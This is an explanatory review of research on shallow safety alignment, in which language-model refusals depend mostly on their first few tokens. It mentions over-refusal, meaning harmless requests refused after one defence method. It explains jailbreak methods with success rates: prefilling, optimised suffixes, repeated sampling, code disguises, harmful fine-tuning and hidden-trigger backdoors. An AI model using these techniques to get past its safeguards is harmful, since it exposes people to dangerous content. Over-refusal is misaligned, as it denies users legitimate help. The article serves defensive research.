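# Shallow safety alignment: how Xiangyu Qi's idea influenced alignment research

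## What shallow safety alignment means and where the idea came from

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness in how developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. The training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few words of its answer. A model with this weakness responds to a dangerous question with a stock opening such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from it. If the answer starts some other way, either by chance or because someone makes it, the model will often carry on and give the harmful content.

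The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, June 2024). Xiangyu Qi, the lead author, and four of the seven co-authors were then at Princeton University, and the other three were at Google DeepMind. The following year, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2025), one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave the paper one of its three Outstanding Paper awards, from an initial pool of 36 candidates. Qi has since finished a doctorate at Princeton, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Qi as a researcher at OpenAI.

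### Tokens, base models and aligned models

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the request and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. Then it repeats the step with the new token added. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

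$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so an early token can swing everything that comes after.

Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. When given a question, it may answer, but it may also repeat the question or add more questions. Further training then produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This stage typically combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well on a learned measure of human preference. Meta's Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat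 is its aligned version. Google's Gemma models come in similar pairs. Both companies released both versions, so researchers can compare them directly.

Two tools make the comparison possible. One is prefilling: the researcher fixes the first tokens of the answer and lets the model continue from there. The other is KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

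$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It equals zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. To get a per-token figure, researchers give the base model and the aligned model the same request and the same partial answer, compute the divergence for the next token, then move along one position and do it again. The result is a profile of where in an answer alignment training has changed the model's predictions.

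### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suspicion that alignment might not change a model very much is about a year older than Qi's paper. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. They then tested whether a small number of good examples would be enough to turn a base model into a decent assistant, as the hypothesis implies.

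"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no RLHF. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers uniform in style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the resulting model, LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

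This evidence is striking but indirect. It shows that a little training can have a large effect, and one has to infer that the training taught the model little. It also offers little evidence about safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

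More direct evidence came at the end of the same year from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's choice. Across 1,000 queries with a Llama-2 pair, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that were not the base model's first choice mostly concerned style ("Thank", "However", "Here") or caution and refusal ("sorry", "cannot"), while words that carried an answer's factual content were mostly the first choice of both models.

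Lin and colleagues also found that the differences between the base and aligned models, measured by KL divergence, shrink as an answer goes on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's chosen token ranks, on average, within the base model's top five. They concluded that a base model given a suitable opening behaves much like an aligned one. They then used this idea to build URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts a system prompt and as few as three example answers before the query. On their tests, it matched or beat some models that had received full alignment training.

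### Qi's two founding experiments

Lin and colleagues asked whether alignment training is necessary at all, while Qi and colleagues asked what the same pattern means for safety. Qi's group tied it to several known kinds of jailbreak (methods of getting an aligned model to answer harmfully) and proposed remedies, mainly training on texts in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. In the version published by ICLR, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) credit Lin's group and two others with noticing similar token-by-token effects, and they acknowledge that earlier attacks had exploited the weakness in various forms. They claim the unifying notion as their contribution, rather than the discovery of the pattern.

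Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if the training mainly changes the base model's predictions over the first few output tokens to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep safety alignment, by contrast, can return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues first tested how much a refusal's opening words alone affect a model's safety. Aligned models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers prefilled these openings, known as refusal prefixes, into the answers of the base models, which had received no safety training. GPT-4 then judged whether each finished answer was harmful.

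| Opening prefilled into the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the base Llama-2-7B model's answers with "I cannot fulfill" reduces its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 5.4%. People who write those words don't usually go on to fulfill the request, and a base model has been trained on a great deal of what people write. In the 2024 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues said that this prefix makes a base model as safe as an aligned one. That is slightly too strong, because 5.4% of 330 answers is about 18 harmful ones, and the aligned Llama gave none. The judging was also lenient in one respect, since an answer counted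 as harmful only if it got the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale. In the conference version, they say only that the gap narrows considerably.

Training could therefore make a base model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening tokens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a base model starts its answer to a harmful request with a compliant token half the time, and after such a start gives the harmful content 80% of the time. The probability of a harmful answer produced this way is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, the product drops to 0.0008, and a tester who samples a hundred answers will probably see nothing wrong. But prefilling the compliant token raises the first probability to 1, so the model answers harmfully 80% of the time, twice the base model's rate without prefilling. Deep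 safety alignment would make the second probability small too. If it were 0.01, the same prefill would produce a harmful answer 1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to reduce the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally starts explaining how to do something terrible and then declines mid-sentence. In RLHF, the model is rewarded or penalized for answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would come next. In the invented example, one in every thousand answers generated during training would open by complying.

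The second experiment tested whether real aligned models take the shortcut, which the evidence so far does not prove. Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with a harmful answer generated by a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo. At each token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

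Lin and colleagues compared the two models on answers that the aligned model had written itself, where one would expect them to agree once the answer is under way. Qi and colleagues compared them on harmful answers that the aligned model would normally never write. Their important finding is that divergence is low after the early peak, so several tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions look much like those of a model with no safety training. The early peak itself is less informative, because Lin's group had seen a similar one outside any safety-specific setting.

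In the conference version, Qi and colleagues note that KL divergence measures how far two models differ, not which of them is safer, so a large gap late in an answer could in principle reflect a change for the worse. They raise this caveat about their own attempt to deepen a model's alignment, and they use attack tests to determine whether the model became safer. The caveat is less of a problem for the original finding, because when two distributions nearly coincide, the direction of the remaining difference hardly matters. A narrower concern is that the experiment covered only two model families at the 7-billion-parameter size, with harmful answers from a single source.

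### How well the hypothesis fits safety

Qi and colleagues offer their results as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis and add a concrete mechanism. Later researchers have mostly accepted the link between shallow safety alignment and this hypothesis without examining it much. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, calls the two ideas closely related and leaves the deeper connection to future work.

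The two claims are different, though. LIMA's hypothesis is that alignment teaches format rather than knowledge, while Qi's claim is about which part of the answer alignment changes. A model could learn to stop and refuse at any point in an answer without learning any new facts. Its alignment would be superficial in LIMA's sense but deep in Qi's. Shallow safety alignment is therefore consistent with LIMA's hypothesis, but the hypothesis could still be true if safety training reached further into the answer than it did in 2024.

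One problem is that the hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody has precisely defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt. Qi's evidence about token positions is arguably a fourth kind.

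Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to replace the vagueness with a measurement. The last step of a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix to score each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base model except that matrix, and trained an adjustment to it so that the base model's token probabilities imitated the aligned model's. The frozen layers relate tokens to one another, so the adjustment can restyle the output but can't change how the model processes the text. They therefore define anything the adjusted matrix can reproduce as superficial.

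The restyling lowered Llama-2-7B's average harm score on AdvBench, a set of harmful questions, from 3.84 to 1.00, the same score as the fully aligned model, and reduced toxic output to zero. On other tasks it recovered only part of the benefit of alignment, on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one example, both models worked out the total of a bakery bill in neat steps, but the restyled base model added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the aligned model got the correct total of $694.

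Chen and colleagues framed this as a test of LIMA's hypothesis, but they found a position profile much like Qi's. The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, where the adjusted matrix brought the divergence close to zero. It was less able to capture the remaining differences later in the answer. This is probably the best evidence that the two senses of "superficial" coincide for refusals, although it comes from harmful questions and not from a test of how the refusals hold up under attack. Their figures are also a reason for caution about reading LIMA as a safety result, because Llama-2-7B with LIMA-style tuning had a harm score of 4.63, worse than the base model. Learning an assistant's format from examples with hardly any refusals seems to have made the model more willing to help with anything.

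*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024), which appeared four months after Qi's paper, is based roughly on the idea that safety may be easier to learn than mathematics. Its ICLR 2026 abstract describes safety training as teaching an otherwise unsafe model to choose between two directions, fulfilling a request or refusing it, which amounts to an implicit yes-or-no classification. Li and Kim also hypothesise that only a few essential components of a model are needed to establish this guardrail. A yes-or-no choice can fit into a token or two, so their account makes it unsurprising that safety training would concentrate at the start of an answer. Their account also allows the model to choose more than once. In a notice from NC State, where both work, Li calls for techniques that let models "continuously re-evaluate" the direction throughout a response, which comes close to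 what Qi means by deep safety alignment.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, treat the evidence as compatible with the modest hypothesis that some training after pretraining changes refusal behaviour more readily than it changes a model's broader knowledge and reasoning. They warn that the evidence does not establish that such training affects only style, and Chen's results in mathematics support this warning. They accept that safety behaviour was concentrated in early tokens in the models and attack settings Qi studied, but not that all aligned models must share this structure or that early tokens explain every jailbreak. Qi and colleagues do not claim that early tokens explain every jailbreak either. They describe shallowness as a simple explanation for various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all".

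## The view that shallowness explains jailbreaks and fine-tuning damage

If safety training mostly makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer, then anything that gets the model to start one should defeat the training. In the two-factor calculation above, an attacker only has to raise the first factor, the probability of a compliant opening, because training has barely changed the second. Qi and colleagues reviewed several known attacks and argued that they all raise this probability, in different ways.

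### Three attacks on a finished model

Prefilling exploits shallow alignment directly. Qi and colleagues began each reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer from their second experiment and let the aligned Llama and Gemma models continue. The attack success rate was near zero with no prefilled tokens and rose quickly to over 50% as they prefilled more.

Optimised suffix attacks change the request instead. A search algorithm finds text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The search usually maximises only the probability of a short agreeing opening, not of a complete harmful answer, because attackers found this goal easy to optimise and good enough in practice. On Qi's account, it is good enough because alignment offers little resistance past the opening. With the same suffix, a deeply aligned model would often agree and then stop.

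Repeated sampling needs no search. The attacker repeats a request many times while varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens. In the earlier invented example, a shallowly aligned model had a 0.0008 chance of answering harmfully. Over a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-0.0008)^{1000}$, or about 55%. With the second factor at 0.01, as in the deeply aligned version, it would be about 1%. More random settings raise the risk further because they make an unusual opening more likely.

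All three kinds of attack predate Qi's paper, and reviewing them shows only that each is consistent with a common cause, not that they share one. An intervention provides better evidence, because if all three attacks exploit the same weakness, a single remedy should make each less effective. Qi's training on recovery examples did lower all three success rates, though it helped least against suffixes. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded more than half the time on the retrained model, which supports Qi and his coauthors' warning that shallowness doesn't explain everything.

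Later work often starts from this account. *ShallowDefend*, a defence from October 2026, treats shallow alignment as a known fact and as the target of prefilling and sampling attacks.

### How fine-tuning undoes a refusal

In a fine-tuning attack, someone with access to an aligned model's weights, or to a company's fine-tuning service, trains the model on a small set of harmful questions and answers. Qi and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 examples and tracked the effect token by token.

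| Training steps | Harmful answers on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of $-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the tokens of each example, so a token contributes a large loss when the model assigns it a low probability. An aligned model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening, so the first few tokens had much higher losses than the rest and produced much larger gradients (which determine how training changes the weights). After a few steps, the model's predictions had moved furthest from the original at those same positions. It is more plausible that six steps removed a habit of opening with "I cannot" than that they taught the model to be harmful throughout an answer.

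Fine-tuning on harmless data also erodes safety, and the researchers offer a hypothesis for why. Alignment also teaches models stock openings for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but task datasets tend to start with the answer. A model that assigns too much probability to these openings then gets large gradients on the first tokens, and the resulting updates may also disrupt its refusal openings.

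The timing of fine-tuning damage fits this view. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, and on SQL Create Context, a set of database-query tasks. After ten steps, the share of its answers that were harmful had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with Samsum and 13.6% with SQL Create Context. After more than 600 steps, the shares were only 25.5% and 14.9%. Most of the damage came at the start, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest, although that coincidence alone doesn't show that the opening tokens caused it.

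### Guarding the first five tokens

To test the idea, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that resists change at chosen positions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The strength of the constraint at position $t$ is $\beta_t$. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by a weight. If $r_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its original one, the weight is

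$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

At the start $r_t = 1$, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The weight falls as the model makes a token more likely than it originally was, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it originally was, the weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 beyond the fifth.

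After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully 88.9% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained models learned harmless tasks about as well as the ordinary ones, though Llama lost some accuracy on grade-school mathematics (37.4% with the constraint, 41.7% without). The method only helps where the defender runs the training, as a company does when it sells fine-tuning as a service, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective.

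Qi and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the constraint was concentrated on the first five tokens by repeating the experiment on Llama with the same $\beta$ everywhere. At a uniform 0.1, which differs from the main setting only in those five positions, harmful answers after the harmful-examples attack went back up to 86.2%. At a uniform 2, they fell to 0.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics task dropped to 2.1%. A uniform 0.5 was a better compromise, with 7.2% harmful answers and 34.8% accuracy, but it was still worse than the main setting on both measures. This is good evidence that protecting the opening tokens matters most against malicious fine-tuning.

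The results differ for the harmless datasets. The constrained runs also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The researchers added it because every weight begins at 1, so the first few full-sized steps could break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. They then tested the constraint and the warm-up separately on Llama. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each kind of training.

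| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, slow start | Constrained | Constrained, slow start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

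(The second row is an attack that trains the model to think of itself as absolutely obedient. The third teaches it to answer harmfully only when a secret phrase appears.)

On Samsum, a slow start alone cut harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone did almost nothing. On the SQL data, either one was enough, and fine-tuning on GSM8K did little damage even without them. The uniform constraint of 0.1, which only weakly constrains the opening of a response, gave 3.9% on Samsum and 3.3% on the SQL data, about the same as a slow start with no constraint. Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety gains come mostly from their objective. That seems right for the harmful examples and the hidden trigger, but for harmless fine-tuning, the slow start accounts for most of the gain.

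This is consistent with the hypothesis about stock openings, in which oversized early updates cause the damage, because a slow start shrinks those updates. But it shrinks them at every position in the answer, so the experiment supports the claim that the first *steps* of harmless fine-tuning do the damage and provides much less evidence about the role of the first *tokens*.

### Why alignment turns out shallow

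Qi's informal explanation was that ordinary training almost never starts a model partway into a harmful answer and teaches it to back out. Three later groups tried to derive the pattern from how training works, and each gave a different reason.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and no failure of training. In this model of alignment, training lowers the expected harm of the model's own answers, with a KL penalty for straying from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that

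$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Training affects the choice of a token only to the extent that the choice changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the answer will be, later choices don't change $h_t$, so the covariance is zero and training gives no signal to change anything after position $k$, which Young calls the harm horizon. Young concludes that more data or better optimisation cannot deepen alignment, and that developers need a different objective, such as one that penalises a model at every position for failing to return to a refusal.

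The proof assumes a fixed and known measure of harm, a single prompt and a single turn of conversation. Its assumption of a horizon is more demanding. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the exact result holds only if the first $k$ tokens determine harm, whatever comes afterwards. A refusal that turned into detailed instructions would have to count as safe, yet real answers sometimes turn this way, as a few of the base Llama model's did after a prefilled refusal. Young also proves a graded version, in which the push from training at a position is small when that token resolves little of the uncertainty about harm. This version is more realistic, but it supports the claim that training affects later tokens weakly rather than the stronger claim that it cannot affect them.

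Young reports no experiments but suggests one. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, changes aimed at the opening will also accidentally alter later predictions. Young predicts that these accidental changes are unrelated to harm, so an aligned model deep in a harmful answer should differ from its base model without being any more likely to refuse. A later result seems to conflict with the stronger claim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method nearly tripled how strongly models suppress the tokens of unsafe answers at positions 20 to 100. The average gap in log-probability from the unaligned model rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This would contradict Young's proof only if the proof covers the method's objective.

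Bochen Lyu and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that alignment is shallow because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training on the remaining tokens changes little. They assume that, past some position, the base model gives each next token in the training answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. When a token's probability is close to 1, a small change in the model's weights barely affects it, and the gradient from each late token shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. With small enough training steps and some smoothness conditions, the late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

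To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory requires, but levelled off at around 0.5. They acknowledge that this supports a "soft" version of the assumption but does not verify it literally. The difference matters because, in ordinary fine-tuning, a token with a probability of 0.5 still pushes on its own score about half as hard as a token with a probability near zero. A refusal can also run to hundreds of tokens, and many moderate pushes could add up to more than a few large ones. The measurement therefore makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it is strong enough to produce the profile Qi saw.

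In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation, that the training signal weakens at later token positions. They argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilutes their gradients, while early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. They regard this as inherent to training a model to predict one token after another. But position alone can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining has the same structure and base models learn to predict tokens well even deep into a text.

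Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence is less direct. They count "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. The count is hard to interpret. Any two models that differ will have such tokens, because each model's probabilities must sum to one. And if these tokens mark places that training failed to reach, one would expect more of them later in an answer, but there are fewer. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to contention between the two models and the later count to weak training, so they interpret the same indicator in two different ways.

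Their intervention is more persuasive. When they penalised tokens that the base model favoured as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers, the success rate of a prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. This shows that exaggerating the difference between the aligned and base models restores refusals. It doesn't show why the difference was small, and it suggests that alignment still had some useful effect past the opening. But the attack fixed only four tokens, so the model may still have been in the part of the answer where ordinary alignment is strong.

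The most direct test of all three theories would be to record the gradient at each token position while aligning a base model. Qi measured gradients during the reverse process, when fine-tuning removes alignment.

The cause might also lie in the alignment data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi (not Xiangyu Qi), Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of an answer is needed to tell which of two answers is better. They cut the ends off the answers in three preference datasets and trained reward models, which learn to score answers, on what was left. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% when trained on full answers, 76.4% when trained on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.9% when trained on the first quarter. DPO showed a similar pattern. Training on the first half of each answer worked as well as training on whole answers, but training on the first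 quarter brought no improvement over the starting model.

Language models had written the answers in those datasets, so the pattern could have been specific to machine-written text. The researchers repeated the reward-model test on answers written by people, and accuracy again held steady when they kept only half of each answer (70.6% against 70.1%). They concede that they have no strong theory of why this happens. Good answers may simply tend to be good throughout, so the first half could predict the verdict even if the second half is informative too. Training on only the second halves would help test this explanation.

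*Shallow Preference Signals* extends the idea of shallowness from safety to preferences in general, and it fits Young's view that the early part of an answer largely settles the verdict. But "early" here means the first 40 or 50% of an answer, far more than the handful of tokens in Qi's experiments. A reward model that needs a third or more of an answer to judge it well could in principle provide a training signal well past the opening.

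## The view that safety training should reach deeper into the answer

Ordinary training almost never shows a model how to stop a harmful answer it has already begun, so Qi's group wrote training texts that do. In the two-factor calculation, these texts are meant to lower the second factor, the chance that a harmful opening leads to a harmful answer.

### Training on answers that break off

Qi and colleagues call these texts safety recovery examples. They collected 256 harmful instructions and paired each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer written by a jailbroken copy of the same model. Each time an example comes up in training, the procedure draws a number $k$. Half the time $k$ is zero, and the example is a normal refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, followed by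 the refusal. The switch often comes mid-sentence, so the text is not coherent English.

The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ the refusal. The first term rewards the model for giving the refusal a high probability after a harmful start. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model gets no practice in writing them. The second term preserves usefulness: $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the answer that Llama-2-7B-Chat originally gave to it. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the ordinary instructions carry four-fifths of the weight. The whole run takes about 160 training steps.

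Meta has not published the data and pipeline it used to align Llama-2, so the researchers had to retrain the finished chat model instead of aligning a base model from scratch. They call this approach sub-optimal, but the results were still strong.

| Attack | Success on original model | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
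| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Code-based attack | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The model lost little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

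The 256 extra refusals might have helped wherever in the answer they started, so Qi and colleagues tested how much depth matters. They varied the maximum length of the harmful text before a refusal and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. The table shows how often prefilling attacks of different lengths then succeeded.

| Longest cut in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
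|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained on cuts of at most 5 tokens resists a 5-token prefill, but a 40-token prefill still succeeds 41.8% of the time. Recovery carries over somewhat to depths beyond those used in training, as the 25-token row shows. The comparison is good evidence that training depth matters for prefilling. There is no such comparison for suffixes or repeated sampling, so extra practice at refusing may explain part of the improvement there.

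Fine-tuning could still easily undo the retrained model's safety training. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model answered harmfully 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model, and an attack that plants a hidden trigger succeeded 80.0% of the time. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than it had to the original model. After training on the Samsum dialogues, 2.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 23.4%. Adding the constrained objective lowered the rate after training on harmful examples to 5.2%, but the constraint alone gave 4.6% on the original model.

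### A switch to refusal at every position

Yuan and colleagues published a similar remedy, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, in July 2024, a month after Qi's paper first appeared, and they describe the two as concurrent. Their starting point was that refusal words in safety training data nearly always come at the beginning of an answer. The models they tested showed the same pattern. Across 800 queries that used various attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within its first five tokens 478 times and later than that only twice.

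They also argue that a model may need to refuse partway through an answer even when no one has tampered with the opening. At the start, the model has only the request to go on. If someone has disguised the request, for example as a programming task, its purpose may become clear only once the answer is under way.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, has a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big].$$

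The first part is nearly the same as Qi's, except that the cut can fall anywhere in the harmful answer. The second part trains the model to produce "sorry" next at every position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 examples of switching to a refusal, compared with one in the first part. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral base models this way on 3,000 harmful instructions, mixed with 60,000 ordinary ones.

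They compared their method with several others, including Qi's, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Against a text-completion attack, which gets a model to treat a request as a passage to continue, 4.0% of attempts succeeded with their method and 25.0% with Qi's, the best of the alternatives. Against a code-based attack, 21.5% succeeded with their method and 73.0% with the best alternative.

| Training of Llama 3 70B | Text-completion attack | Code-based attack |
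|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With the first part only | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With the second part only | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

The first part alone scores the same 25.0% as Qi's method, as expected from such similar training, and doesn't help at all against the code-based attack. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers doesn't help against that attack either. So the gain seems to come from practising the switch at every position, not just from seeing harmful answers during training.

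The method has a serious side effect. On XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. A model that refuses almost anything suspicious will also resist attacks, which could make the results above look better than they are. But when Yuan and colleagues added 200 borderline examples to the training data, over-refusal fell to 18.0%, while the average success rate of six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%, compared with 70.6% under ordinary safety tuning. Over-refusal can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement. The 18.0% is probably a little too low, because the added examples came from XSTest itself and the researchers measured over-refusal on the remaining questions.

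### Erasing the harmful text

A model that refuses halfway through an answer has already shown the user the first half. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, dealt with this by giving the model a way to delete what it has written. They reasoned that it may be easier for a model to recognise harmful text after writing some of it than to prevent every harmful answer. This appears to be parallel work, because they cite earlier research by Qi on fine-tuning attacks but not the paper on shallow alignment.

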